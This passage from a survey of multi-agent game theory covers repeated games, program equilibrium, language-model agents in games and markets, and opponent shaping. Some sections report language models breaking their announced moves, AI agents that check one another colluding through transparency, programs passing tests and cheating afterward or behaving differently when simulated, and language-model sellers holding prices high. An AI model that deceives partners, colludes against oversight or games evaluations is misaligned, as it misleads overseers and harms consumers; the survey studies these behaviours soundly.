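which is the chance that two independent draws would disagree. An agent that is 90 percent sure of one strategy and gives 10 percent to another loses at most 0.18. If it is 99 percent sure, it loses at most about 0.02.

The theorem for these agents requires that they see every move and that each agent's list of possible strategies is finite and includes the one its opponent uses. Beliefs must also eventually concentrate on that strategy, or on others that would make every plan equally profitable. The theorem does not cover games like rock-paper-scissors. It avoids Nachbar's impossibility result by requiring agents to predict only the play that actually occurs, as in Thomas Norman (2022). Under these conditions, play almost surely comes as close as desired to a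 Nash equilibrium of the remaining game and stays there.

The theorem doesn't limit how long the agents take to reach an equilibrium or determine which one they reach. Suppose an agent believes that its partner is grim with probability 0.9 and an unconditional cooperator with probability 0.1. While both cooperate, the agent can't tell which type its partner is. Each round it has a 10 percent chance of drawing "unconditional cooperator", to which the best reply is defection. It therefore defects after about ten rounds on average, and if the partner is grim, cooperation ends permanently. Permanent defection and continued cooperation are both consistent with the theorem. An agent that weighted both possibilities by their probabilities would have expected 17.6 from permanent defection and 30 from cooperation, so it would have kept cooperating.

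Kang tested three decision rules by having two copies of Qwen 3.5-27B play each other. Under direct choice, the model picked a move with its reasoning mode switched off. Under next-move prediction, it predicted the opponent's move and then chose its own. Under strategy inference, it named the opponent's likely strategy, and software then simulated several plans against that strategy and picked the best.

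The five games were a Prisoner's Dilemma, a coordination game in which the players prefer different outcomes, a game of price promotions, a game between a helper and a recipient who may shirk, and a game between a buyer and a seller who may deliver poor quality. Each pair played at least 200 rounds, then had a 75 percent chance of continuing after each round. Kang ran each setup 20 times. The table shows the share of correct play in rounds 190 to 200. "Any equilibrium" includes both single-round equilibrium moves and moves from a cooperative pattern.

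| | Direct choice | Next-move prediction | Strategy inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Any equilibrium** | 100% in four games, 0% in the quality game | 100% | 100% |
| **Cooperative pattern** | 0% | 0% | 99.5–100% |
| **Cooperative pattern, own payoffs learned from noisy results** | 0–10% | 0–15% | 73–79% |

The middle row fits the tit-for-tat example. Predicting the next move was enough to find some equilibrium but never to keep up the cooperative pattern. However, for the two cooperative rows, the prompt described the pattern and told the agents to expect their opponent to follow it, so the experiment tested whether they could carry out a cooperative plan, which is easier than finding one. Much of the foresight also came from the software that compared plans. The results are therefore good evidence that looking ahead matters, but weaker evidence that a model will do it unaided.

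### Programs that read each other

Agents that can read each other's programs may be able to cooperate without repeated rounds. In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) used the fact that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that another program can read. In his game, each player submits a program that reads the other's code and then chooses a move. Suppose both dataset agents submit this program: cooperate if the other program is an exact copy of this one, and otherwise defect. Each gets 3, while a player who submits anything else faces defection and gets at most 1. Even if the agents swap datasets only once, the two programs are therefore a Nash equilibrium of the program-choosing game, which Tennenholtz called a program equilibrium. Similar programs can support about as wide a range of outcomes as the folk theorem allows in repeated games.

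This equilibrium is so fragile that renaming one variable in one copy of the program would break it. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that if two communities write slightly different versions of the program, the versions defect against each other.

In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) designed programs that base their choice on what the other program will do, however its code is written. One of them, FairBot, cooperates only if it finds a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each must first prove that the other will. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in logic. If a formal system can prove the statement "if X has a proof, then X is true", it can also prove X. Let X be "both programs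 cooperate". If X had a proof, both programs would find it and cooperate, so X would be true. The system can prove this conditional statement, so it can also prove X, and both programs cooperate. As long as the system proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

It makes a large difference whether a program requires proof before cooperating or before defecting. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, studied programs that search only for proofs up to a fixed length. They considered a game between "defect unless there is proof of cooperation" and "cooperate unless there is proof of defection". Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" turns each program into the other, so by symmetry they must make opposite moves. The first program never cooperates with a defector, so it must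 defect. In the dataset swap, it would get 5 and the more generous program would get nothing.

Duclaux and colleagues also combined program reading with selection. They took eight programs, computed how each would play against the others, and ran the replicator dynamics from random starting populations. Every simulated population reached full cooperation, although mutual defection was still an equilibrium. Unconditional cooperators, which died out in the simple population of cooperators and defectors, survived in most of these simulated populations, but only alongside programs that defect against defectors.

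Real agents usually know less about one another than this. When each program received only an uncertain belief about its opponent's code, less transparency generally meant less cooperation, both in the most cooperative equilibrium and in what selection produced, with exceptions in narrow ranges at low transparency. In the extreme case, every player can change what its program does without changing what the others see. A theorem in the paper shows that the outcomes of pure equilibria (those in which nobody randomizes over programs) are then the same as in the original game. Tests on sample inputs have this weakness if an agent can tell them from real transactions, because it can pass the tests and cheat afterward. Duclaux and colleagues worry mainly about too much cooperation, since AI agents that are supposed to check one another could use transparency to collude.

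### Programs that simulate each other

It may be impossible to prove anything useful about the output of a large neural network, but another program can still run the network. However, if two programs each begin by simulating the other, neither ever finishes. In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) proposed a simple solution, a program that cooperates immediately with a small probability $\varepsilon$ and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the result. Two such programs produce a chain of simulations that ends when one of them cooperates immediately. The others copy that move, so both players cooperate. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the chain contains 19 simulations on average.

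Suppose one player switches to a program that defects with probability $d$. The simulating program then cooperates with probability $1-(1-\varepsilon)d$, and in the dataset swap the defector's expected payoff is

$$3 - (1-3\varepsilon)d - (1-\varepsilon)d^2.$$

If $\varepsilon$ is at most 1/3, any amount of defection lowers this payoff. Tit-for-tat deters defection in the repeated dataset swap under the same condition if $\varepsilon$ is instead the chance that the game ends after each round, which makes the discount factor at least 2/3. The actual swap happens only once, but the simulations work like earlier rounds of a repeated game. This requires that the other program can't tell when it is in a simulation. Otherwise it could cooperate there and defect in the real swap.

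Oesterheld's program doesn't extend easily to three players. If each program simulates two others, each simulation starts 1.9 new ones on average when $\varepsilon = 0.05$, so the expected number grows exponentially. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all programs the same sequence of random numbers, which determines how deep the simulations go. Each program runs the others at smaller depths, so the process always ends. Each program can also examine the whole simulated history to identify who defected first, which it must do to punish the right player.

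With shared random numbers, these programs can support any average outcome that gives every player more than its guaranteed minimum. Without shared random numbers, they can't support some cooperative outcomes. In one of the paper's examples, three pirates can take 10 gold pieces each by cooperating. A pirate's program can defect with probability 3/4, using a single random draw that stays the same in every simulation. The other programs draw their own numbers, so they can't time their punishments to match its defections. The defector gets more than 10.6 pieces on average, whatever punishment the others choose.

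### What language models do with an opponent's code

Language models offer a less exact way to read a program. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) proposes using them as approximate interpreters of an opponent's code. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested this ability by giving 12 models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asking whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds against an unconditional cooperator. OpenAI's o4-mini was right 88 percent of the time when the researchers removed comments and informative class names, and 84 percent when they replaced all names with meaningless strings, so it was evidently following the code's logic and not just recognizing famous strategies by name. Models were less accurate on strategies that used randomness.

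Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had the open-weight model Kimi-K2 write programs to play against each other, using the same payoffs as the dataset swap. Each pair played ten matches of ten rounds. Between matches, each agent could study its opponent's previous program and rewrite its own. Some agents had instructions to maximize their payoff, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive when it helped. The deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents.

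The programs relied on reading the opponent's code mostly in the first match. After that, the agents tended to write simple variants of tit-for-tat that responded to past moves. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of transparency from that of repeated play, and simple retaliation may explain most of the cooperation. When the researchers put the average payoffs into the replicator dynamics, all-cooperative and all-deceptive populations were both stable. In a second game, where players collect colored coins on a grid, agents that simply maximized their payoff took over.

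### Working out what others know

Predicting a short program may be easier than working out what another agent knows. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) examines the second task using prediction markets, where traders buy and sell a claim that pays 1 if a particular answer is correct. Three AI traders received private signals that together revealed the answer. They traded in turn, and each could learn about the others' signals from price changes. In theory, the price should approach the claim's true value in all four versions of the market.

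The hardest version resembles the "dirty faces" puzzle. Two people can see each other's faces but not their own, and both know that at least one face is dirty. Someone who sees a clean face knows immediately that their own is dirty, but someone who sees a dirty face has to wait for the other person to react. If the other person says nothing, they must also see a dirty face, so both faces are dirty. With more people, reaching the same conclusion can require more steps of reasoning about what each person knows about the others.

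In January 2026, Galanis ran 1,772 markets with eight models: Claude Haiku 3.5 and 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and 3 Flash, GPT-4o, GPT-5 mini, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 8B. In the two easiest versions, the median market gave the correct answer a probability close to 1. The median fell to 0.73 in the hard version and 0.50 in the hardest, which is no better than chance. In April, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did better in the three easier versions but not in the hardest. When their markets failed, the probability tended to stay near 0.5, whereas many of the earlier models' failed markets had given a wrong answer a high probability. People in related experiments also rarely manage more than two steps of reasoning about one another, so the limit isn't unique to AI.

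The traders' messages suggest that they also planned badly. They were more likely to reveal their signals truthfully in rounds 3, 6 and 9, even when the market lasted nine rounds. They behaved as if the market were about to end, then went back to hiding information. Telling them to maximize their payoff over all remaining rounds did not measurably affect price accuracy. Strategy inference in Kang's experiment worked almost perfectly when software compared the plans, but these traders had to plan for themselves. Newer models may plan better, but instructing an agent to look several rounds ahead doesn't guarantee that it will.

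### Announcements that agents can break

Agents can also predict each other's moves from what they say before acting. In *When Agents Lie* (July 2026), Shi, Zhang and colleagues studied whether GPT-5.2, Llama-4-Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6 keep their word in repeated games. Groups of five agents played six games for ten rounds each. In every round, each agent wrote a private plan, publicly announced a move, and then chose its actual move after hearing all the announcements.

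How often a model broke its announcements depended heavily on the game. The rate ranged from 0 to 62 percent for Claude, from about 15 to 97 percent for GPT, and from 10 to 99 percent for Llama. In the conditions with the most broken announcements, the agent's private plan already included more than 90 percent of the breaks. These plans are text that the model wrote, so they don't prove that it intended to deceive in any deeper sense.

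Agents can break their announcements without hurting anyone. In the Diner's Dilemma, five diners split a bill. An expensive dish is worth 5 extra to the diner who orders it and adds 1.2 to each diner's share of the bill. Everyone gets 3 if they all order cheap dishes and 2 if they all order expensive ones, but each diner gains 3.8 by switching from cheap to expensive. Groups of Llama agents broke 98 percent of their announcements in this game, mostly by announcing the expensive dish and then ordering the cheap one. Their average payoff was 2.99, almost the full cooperative payoff.

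The same habits hurt Llama in mixed groups. When it announced first among four GPT agents, it averaged 0.82 and they averaged 2.37. Among four Claude agents, it averaged 0.02 and they averaged 2.62. When the others announced that they would order the cheap dish, Llama tended to order it too, and the others then ordered the expensive one. If the others always ordered the expensive dish, these averages imply that Llama ordered the cheap one in roughly a third of rounds with GPT and half of rounds with Claude. The gap lasted all ten rounds, although Llama saw everyone's orders after each round. When Llama announced last among the GPT agents, its average fell to 0.23, probably because it had heard more misleading announcements before making its own.

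Claude and GPT did not exploit each other in this game. In the first round, both usually announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one. Within a few rounds, they were truthfully announcing the expensive dish, and their ratings of each other's trustworthiness rose from about 1.3 to 4 out of 5. Their payoffs stayed at 2 because they had learned to predict each other's next orders and kept choosing the best reply.

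## How agents adapt to one another during play

The language models in the Diner's Dilemma adapted by reading what had happened and working out what to expect. Many agents adapt more mechanically, by trying actions and repeating the ones that earn a lot more often. Suppose an agent in the dataset swap faces a partner that sends a good file 80 percent of the time, whatever the agent does. After enough rounds, the agent will find that sending junk earns an average of 4.2 per round and sending a good file earns 2.4, and both averages will stay correct.

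If the partner is learning too, the agent's averages go out of date, because receiving junk changes what the partner does. Researchers call such an environment non-stationary, and most methods for training a single agent assume a stationary one. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* that agents that each pursue their own reward also often settle on a bad equilibrium, such as mutual defection.

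### Learning from payoffs alone

Q-learning is a standard method of this mechanical kind. The agent keeps a table of estimates $Q(s,a)$, each of which is the total discounted payoff it expects from taking action $a$ in situation $s$ and acting as well as it can afterward. When it takes action $a$, it receives a payoff $r$, arrives in a new situation $s'$, and updates one entry:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \delta \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right].$$

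The learning rate $\alpha$ determines how much weight the newest experience gets. Suppose $\alpha = 0.1$, $\delta = 0.9$, and both agents sent good files in the last round. For that situation, the agent's table has 30 for a good file and 20 for junk. The agent tries junk and earns 5, and the best entry for the new situation is 24. The bracket is then $5 + 0.9 \times 24 = 26.6$, and the entry for junk rises to $0.9 \times 20 + 0.1 \times 26.6 = 20.66$. The agent still prefers good files. It tried junk only because Q-learners are usually set to pick a random action with small probability, so that they keep learning about actions that look worse.

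A Q-learning agent's table of values does not represent its partner's strategy. Banchio and Mantegazza (2022) point out in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* that Q-learning would find the best response to a partner whose strategy never changed, but isn't guaranteed to when all the agents are learning.

In 2020 Emilio Calvano and colleagues had pairs of Q-learners set prices in a simulated market, and much of the later research on algorithmic pricing builds on their results. Two firms sell similar products that cost 1 per unit to make, and customers shift gradually toward the cheaper one. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) report in *How language model agents reshape price competition* that the competitive benchmark, the Nash equilibrium of a single round, is a price of about 1.473, and that a price of about 1.925 maximizes the firms' joint profit. Each firm earns 0.223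 per round at the Nash price and 0.337 at the joint-profit price. If one firm cuts its price from 1.925 to 1.66 and the other doesn't, the first earns 0.412 and its rival earns 0.200. These payoffs have the same structure as the dataset swap, and permanent retaliation could sustain the joint-profit price at any discount factor above about 0.39.

The Q-learners in the 2020 experiment often settled on prices well above the competitive level without communicating. When the experimenters forced one of them to cut its price, average prices dropped and then gradually rose again. Calvano and colleagues interpreted this as punishment followed by a return to cooperation. The agents could learn to punish because the situations in their tables included recent prices.

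Strategies are easier to identify with two actions than with many prices, so *Algorithmic Cooperation* (Kasberger, Martin and colleagues, 2026) compared Q-learners with people in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, using 12 combinations of discount factor and reward for mutual cooperation. With the learning settings from the 2020 experiment, people cooperated more in all 12 combinations, and significantly more in eight. Q-learners that experimented more did better than people only when both the discount factor and the reward were very high. Like people, the algorithms sometimes played tit-for-tat, but they hardly ever played grim when they kept the same partner. Some learned to cooperate only after rounds in which both players had defected, so pairs alternated between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. This pattern is hard to interpret as deliberate punishment for defecting.

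### High prices without punishment

Banchio and Mantegazza found that Q-learners can keep cooperating even when they have no way to punish. Their agents keep only one estimate for each action and no record of anyone's past moves. In the dataset swap, suppose that two agents, A and B, ignore future payoffs and have a learning rate of 0.1. They have been cooperating for a while, so each estimates that a good file earns 3, and each still has an estimate of 2.85 for junk from earlier rounds. Then A happens to try junk.

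| | A: good file | A: junk | B: good file | B: junk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Before the experiment** | 3.00 | 2.85 | 3.00 | 2.85 |
| **After A sends junk and B a good file** | 3.00 | 3.07 | 2.70 | 2.85 |
| **After both send junk** | 3.00 | 2.86 | 2.70 | 2.67 |

A's experiment earns 5, so A now prefers junk. B earns nothing, so B also prefers junk. In the next round both send junk, earn 1 each, and lower their estimates for it, so both prefer good files again. Neither agent responded to the other's move or expected a response to its own, though to an observer this would look like a cheat, a punishment and a reconciliation. They returned to cooperation because each had formed its estimate for good files while the other was cooperating, and stopped updating that estimate once it switched to junk.

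Banchio and Mantegazza call this link between the two agents' estimates spontaneous coupling. Real runs are less regular than the example, and their analysis predicts cycles in which the agents cooperate most of the time. They trace the coupling to unequal learning speeds, because an agent updates its estimates for frequent actions much faster than for rare ones. If A and B also learned after each round what the action they didn't take would have earned, the estimate for junk would overtake the estimate for a good file after one round and stay ahead, because junk always earns 1 or 2 more. Banchio and Mantegazza prove that algorithms that update all actions at the same speed learn to avoid dominated strategies, so better feedback leads these learners to compete more.

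If coupling causes high prices, those prices should depend on agents repeatedly meeting the same partner, because only then do their estimates rise and fall together. Arslan, Kim and Xiao (2026) tested this in *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents*, using a version of the 2020 market. Four agents either kept their partners or changed them at random, and either saw their rivals' prices or did not. A Q-learning table set the prices, with a learning rate of 0.15 and a discount factor of 0.95. An attached language model had almost no effect on them. Each of the 40 runs lasted 8,000 rounds.

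Keeping the same partner raised profits by an average of 0.27 over training (95 percent confidence interval 0.20 to 0.35), on a scale where 0 is the Nash profit and 1 is the joint-monopoly profit. When rivals' prices were hidden, no agent could respond to a price cut, yet the difference was 0.52 at the end of training. With visible prices, it had faded by then. Arslan and colleagues had not planned this breakdown in advance, but it is strong evidence that persistent partners can raise prices without any threat. The evidence that coupling explains this is weaker, since the results matched the direction of only about half of their specific predictions about coupling.

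### When gradient learning reaches equilibrium

Other learners adjust their strategies gradually. If $x_i$ is agent $i$'s strategy and $u_i$ its payoff, a gradient learner moves in the direction that raises its own payoff while treating everyone else's strategy as fixed:

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = \frac{\partial u_i}{\partial x_i}.$$

In a single dataset swap, an agent that cooperates with probability $x$ against a partner that cooperates with probability $y$ has an expected payoff of $1 + 4y - x - xy$. The derivative with respect to $x$ is $-(1+y)$, which is always negative, so both agents learn to defect, which is the Nash equilibrium of this game. Defectors had the same advantage of $1+y$ under the replicator dynamics, where it drove out cooperators.

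Reaching equilibrium at all depends on how the agents' incentives fit together. Let $F(x)$ be the list of all the agents' derivatives when their strategies are $x$. A sufficient condition for convergence is that, for any two different combinations of strategies $x$ and $z$,

$$(F(x)-F(z))\cdot(x-z) < 0.$$

If every derivative is zero at an equilibrium $x^*$, the agents' squared distance from it changes at the rate $2F(x)\cdot(x-x^*)$. The condition makes this rate negative everywhere else, so the agents keep moving closer to $x^*$. For example, suppose two firms with no costs choose outputs $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the market price is $12 - x_1 - x_2$. Firm 1's derivative is $12 - 2x_1 - x_2$, and firm 2's is the same with the outputs swapped. This market meets the condition, so gradient learning leads each firm to produce 4 and earn 16. They could each earn 18 by producing 3, but gradient learning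 moves them away from that outcome.

Matching pennies fails the condition. Let $x$ and $y$ be the two agents' strategies, each ranging from $-1$ (always tails) to $1$ (always heads). One agent's expected payoff is $xy$ and the other's is $-xy$, so the derivatives with respect to their own strategies are $y$ and $-x$. If the agents adjust continuously along these gradients, they circle the equilibrium at $(0,0)$ at a constant distance. If they move in steps of size $\alpha$, each step multiplies the squared distance from equilibrium by $1+\alpha^2$, and they spiral outward until a strategy reaches $-1$ or $1$. In games with more players or actions, learning can also become chaotic. So a Nash equilibrium predicts where learning agents will end up only in some games.

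### Shaping another agent's learning

A gradient learner treats its partner as fixed even though the partner is learning. In opponent shaping, an agent takes advantage of this by choosing a strategy partly for its effect on what the other agent learns. Opponent shaping began with LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness), which Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced in 2018. As *AI Finds A Way* (2026) explains, LOLA agents use an explicit model of their opponent to account for how their own actions affect its next update.

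Let $\theta$ be the LOLA agent's strategy and $\phi$ its partner's, and let $V_1$ and $V_2$ be their payoffs. The partner is about to move from $\phi$ to $\phi + \alpha\,\partial V_2/\partial\phi$. The LOLA agent therefore changes $\theta$ in the direction

$$\frac{\partial V_1}{\partial\theta} + \alpha\,\frac{\partial V_1}{\partial\phi}\,\frac{\partial^2 V_2}{\partial\theta\,\partial\phi}.$$

The first term is the ordinary gradient. The second multiplies how much the LOLA agent gains from a change in its partner's strategy by how much $\theta$ affects the partner's learning.

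In the repeated dataset swap, suppose the LOLA agent copies its partner's last move with probability $\theta$ and otherwise sends junk. The partner sends a good file with probability $\phi$ in every round. Without discounting, their average payoffs are

$$V_1 = 1 + 4\phi - \theta\phi - \theta\phi^2, \qquad V_2 = 1 + 4\theta\phi - \phi - \theta\phi^2.$$

At $\theta = \phi = 1/2$, the first term of the update is $-0.75$, because copying a good file reduces the agent's payoff more than sending junk does. An ordinary gradient learner would therefore copy less. If $\theta$ fell below one third while $\phi$ stayed at one half, the partner would start learning to defect. But the second term is $\alpha \times 3 \times 3 = 9\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the partner's learning rate, so a LOLA agent copies more if $\alpha$ is above 1/12. It gives up some payoff now to make cooperation more rewarding for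 its partner.

LOLA requires the opponent's learning rule and payoffs, and it becomes inconsistent if the opponent is also trying to shape it. M-FOS, a later method from 2022, learned to shape opponents without an explicit model of them. Shaping does not always help both sides, because the best strategy against a simple learner is often to extort it by leading it to cooperate much more than the shaping agent does. Weis and colleagues found that attempts at extortion can nevertheless end in cooperation. They trained small sequence models on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, with half of the games against another learner and half against fixed strategies drawn at random. This variety taught the models to identify their opponent and adapt to it within a game. This adaptation made them vulnerable to extortion, and when two agents tried to extort each other, both learned to cooperate more.

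Both sources of this pressure were necessary. Models that trained only against another learner ended in mutual defection. So did models that were told what kind of opponent they faced, because they no longer had to infer it. In the repeated games of earlier sections, recognizing a partner helped cooperation by allowing retaliation. Here, telling the models their opponent's type removed the need to learn the skill that led to cooperation.

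DUOS is probably the strongest recent successor to LOLA. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe this learning rule in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*. They trained a neural network to produce the rule. After each match, the network takes as input the agent's own payoff table and its record of the match, then adjusts how likely the agent is to cooperate after each possible outcome. It has no access to the opponent's strategy, payoffs or learning rule. In the main experiments, a match had 20 rounds and the agents played 50 matches.

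When DUOS played a gradient learner, with the same payoffs as in the dataset swap, both agents cooperated in about half the rounds at first. By the end, the gradient learner cooperated in 92.9 percent of rounds and DUOS in only 16.4 percent. These rates imply that DUOS earned about 4.4 per round and the gradient learner about 0.6, less than the 1 it could have guaranteed itself by always defecting. Lee and colleagues also replayed the games with DUOS fixed at its final strategy from the first match onward, and the gradient learner then cooperated in only 14.1 percent of rounds. The gradient learner therefore learned to cooperate because DUOS changed its strategy during play. When two copies of DUOS played each other, they cooperated in 99.8 percent of their final rounds.

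DUOS had the best average score across five games, although it ranked fifth in one of them. In the Prisoner's Dilemma it had the highest average payoff despite earning less than its opponent in six of eight pairings, because mutual cooperation pays more than narrowly beating an opponent when both earn little. In the most complex game, where players collect colored coins on a grid, DUOS's rule became ordinary reinforcement learning and did not shape opponents. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) reports that language model agents can also shape other learners, steering them toward exploitation in some repeated games and toward mutually beneficial coordination in others.

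### Language models that set prices

A language model can also adapt without changing its weights, by reading a record of past rounds and keeping notes. In October 2026, Bichler and colleagues published a study of such agents in price competition, mostly using Google's Gemini 3 Flash. In their main market, sellers offer identical goods that cost them 0.10 per unit, customers pay at most 0.36, and the seller with the lowest price supplies all 1,000 units. Sellers who tie for the lowest price share the sales. Most agents choose from 21 prices, in steps of 0.013.

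If $n$ sellers all charge $k$ steps above cost, each earns an amount proportional to $k/n$. A seller that undercut the others by one step would earn $k-1$ on the same scale. The shared price is therefore a Nash equilibrium only if $k \le n/(n-1)$, so it can be at most 0.126 with two sellers and 0.113 with three or more.

Bichler and colleagues first tested seven conventional learning algorithms in all 28 pairings. After 10 million rounds, 25 pairings had reached competitive prices. The clearest exception was a pair of agents using the upper confidence bound method, which favors actions whose payoffs are still uncertain. They stayed near the ceiling at 0.343. Learning was often slow. When neither algorithm used its rival's price to work out what other prices would have earned, pairings took a median of about 600,000 rounds to settle.

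The language-model agents came in two main setups. A history agent sees every recent price, including its rival's, and sets one price each round. A summary agent sees statistics on its own past prices and profits, and every 25 or 50 rounds it assigns a probability to each possible price. Summary agents took 71 to 72 percent of total profit over 2,000 rounds against four conventional algorithms that learned only from their own results. They did this by undercutting opponents that had not yet learned to charge less. A history agent did much worse against a faster algorithm that used its rival's prices; the algorithm took 71 percent of the profit over 300 rounds.

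When two history agents played each other, they kept prices about 88 percent of the way from cost to the ceiling, and consumers got 15 percent of the total surplus. When two summary agents played each other, they moved close to the lowest prices, and consumers got 95 percent. To find out which part of the setup mattered, Bichler and colleagues changed one part of the history agents' setup at a time in the market from the 2020 experiment. The index below is averaged over five runs and is 0 at the Nash price and 1 at the joint-profit price.

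| Setup | Price index |
|---|---|
| **History agents** | 0.97 |
| **Probabilities instead of a single price** | 1.07 |
| **Rival's price hidden** | 0.56 |
| **Summary instead of full history** | 0.53 |
| **Summary, rival's price hidden** | 0.31 |
| **Summary, rival's price hidden, probabilities, one decision every 50 rounds** | 0.14 |

The information the agents saw had a much larger effect than how they stated their prices. But with the rival's price hidden, individual runs ranged from about 0.25 to 0.93, so the average for that condition is uncertain. The result fits the theory of repeated games, in which better monitoring makes it easier to sustain high prices. It contrasts with coupling, where better feedback about the payoffs of other actions makes simple learners more competitive. A developer therefore can't tell whether more information will raise or lower prices without knowing how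 the agent uses it.

### Why more sellers did not mean lower prices

High prices normally become harder to sustain as sellers join a market. At the ceiling price, $n$ sellers split the total profit, and a seller that undercuts the others slightly can take nearly all of it. If competitive profit is close to zero, permanent retaliation deters undercutting when the discount factor is at least $1 - 1/n$. This threshold is 0.50 for two sellers, 0.67 for three and 0.75 for four, so a few more sellers do not rule out high prices if the agents give enough weight to later profits.

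In the experiment with identical goods, the average price over the last 100 rounds was 0.26 with three history agents and 0.36, the ceiling, with four. The group of three kept restoring a high price and then undercutting it. The group of four also failed to hold high prices at first, but from round 74 on, all four stayed at the ceiling and split the profit equally. Each result comes from a single 300-round run, so the group of three could easily have the higher average price in another run.

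The kinds of agents in the market seem to have mattered more than their number. Bichler and colleagues paired a history agent with a summary agent that decided every round and could also see its rival's prices. The summary agent matched the history agent's ceiling price in two thirds of rounds and undercut it by one step in the rest, which gave it about two thirds of the profit. The history agent stayed at the ceiling despite the lost profit, so the average market price stayed at 0.356. When the summary agent could not see its rival's price, the two agents' prices cycled repeatedly and averaged 0.26.

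In mixed markets, a high price can survive one agent that occasionally undercuts it, but it collapsed when a third agent was added and several competed to be the cheapest. Every three-seller market that combined history and summary agents ended between 0.112 and 0.118, at or near the competitive level. With one history agent and two summary agents, the history agent priced just below the others' lowest prices. It earned 89 percent of the profit when rivals' prices were visible and all of it when they were hidden. With two history agents and one summary agent, the history agents undercut each other and earned 61 and 34 percent of the profit.

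Prices were also high when the agents used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra instead of Gemini. In one run without extended reasoning, a history agent and a single-price agent with summarized history stayed at the price ceiling in almost every round. With medium reasoning, the price was still 0.34, but the history agent took 96 percent of the profit.

### Firms that choose output

Firms can also raise prices by producing less. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (January 2026), Deshpande and Jacobson studied agents that choose how much to produce, with total output determining the price. Each firm could also invest up to a fifth of its baseline profit to reduce its production cost. The agents saw their own past decisions and results, total output and the market price, but not the formulas that connected them.

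GPT-4, the main model, found the equilibrium output and investment in all three runs against a firm that always produced the Nash amount, and in all three against a firm that always chose the best response to the previous round. But when two GPT-4 agents played each other in nine runs of 300 rounds, output fell to as little as half the Nash level. Average prices ranged from 110 percent to more than 180 percent of the Nash price, and prices at times exceeded twice the Nash price.

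In a market of five GPT-4 firms with baseline shares of 35, 25, 20, 15 and 5 percent, average prices were 12 to 32 percent above the Nash price. The four larger firms produced less than their equilibrium amounts, while the smallest produced more and earned over twice its equilibrium profit. A firm with 5 percent of the market barely affects the price, so it gains little by producing less. When Deshpande and Jacobson replaced the two largest firms with best-response agents, the price fell almost to the Nash level.

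### Telling collusion from a failure to optimize

A high price alone doesn't show why it is high. In the linear market from the gradient example, two firms that produce 3 units each earn 18 each. Either could earn 20.25 by producing 4.5 while the other kept producing 3. If a firm keeps producing 3 because its rival would retaliate and make the increase unprofitable, it is colluding strategically. If the rival would not retaliate, the firm is missing out on extra profit.

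Deshpande and Jacobson argue that their agents colluded deliberately. The agents chose investments close to the optimum, so they could optimize at least one decision. From every state observed in the two-firm runs, two simulated best-response agents would also have come within 1 percent of the Nash output in an average of three steps, but they knew the profit formula, unlike GPT-4. GPT-4's success against the other kinds of firm is better evidence that it could optimize. However, those opponents either never changed or settled quickly, while another GPT-4 agent might keep changing. The results are consistent with strategic restraint, but they don't rule out that the two agents confused each other as they learned.

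A more direct test would make one agent deviate and measure its profit over the following rounds. Bichler and colleagues propose testing whether any alternative policy would earn substantially more, given how the other agents respond. They did not run this test, and they avoid calling their high prices equilibria. Their history agents often wrote that undercutting would start a price war and sometimes rejected a profitable cut for that reason. This suggests strategic restraint, but the reasons a model writes may not have determined its choice.

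The rival's response also needs a benchmark, because a firm may answer a price cut with its own cut just to earn more profit. In the 2020 market, the best response to a price of 1.925 is about 1.66, and the best response to 1.66 is about 1.56. A firm that only maximized its current-round profit would therefore lower its price after a rival's cut, without intending to punish anyone. Arslan and colleagues calculated that, when the rival could see the cut, such responses accounted for a third to a half of what a standard test would count as punishment. After they subtracted this part, their evidence for learned punishment was inconclusive.

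Output choices could show more clearly whether a firm is retaliating. In the linear market, a firm's best response is to produce 4.5 when its rival produces 3, and 3.75 when its rival produces 4.5. A firm that only maximized current profit would therefore produce less after its rival expanded. If a firm produced more instead, retaliation would be a more plausible explanation.

Experimenters can also replace one of the agents to test for coupling, since coupling depends on two learners sharing a history. However, a price that stays high after the replacement is not necessarily a new strategic choice. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) found that collusive habits can outlast the incentive that produced them, and that an agent with memory can carry them over to a new partner.

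## When one developer's model guides many agents

In the pricing experiments, each agent was a separate player, even when both sellers ran on the same model. If one company's model sets prices for both sellers, that company could instead be the only player, with the two agents carrying out its choices. The number of players depends on who decides how the agents behave and whether they consider how those agents fare against one another.

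### A game between providers

Shaki and colleagues model this idea. A large population of clients plays many copies of the same game at once, with players matched at random. The game has several roles, such as buyer and seller. Every client follows instructions from one of a few providers, such as the developer of the model it runs on. Each provider knows what share of clients every provider guides, but not which provider guides a particular client's opponent. It chooses instructions for each role to maximize its clients' total payoff, so the providers are playing a meta-game with one another.

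In the main example, the clients play a Prisoner's Dilemma with losses. Two cooperators lose 2 each, and two defectors lose 4 each. A cooperator who meets a defector loses 5, while the defector loses nothing. One provider guides 90 percent of the clients in each role and the other guides 10 percent. If the small provider's clients defect, the large provider can choose among these instructions:

| Large provider's instruction | Average payoff of its clients |
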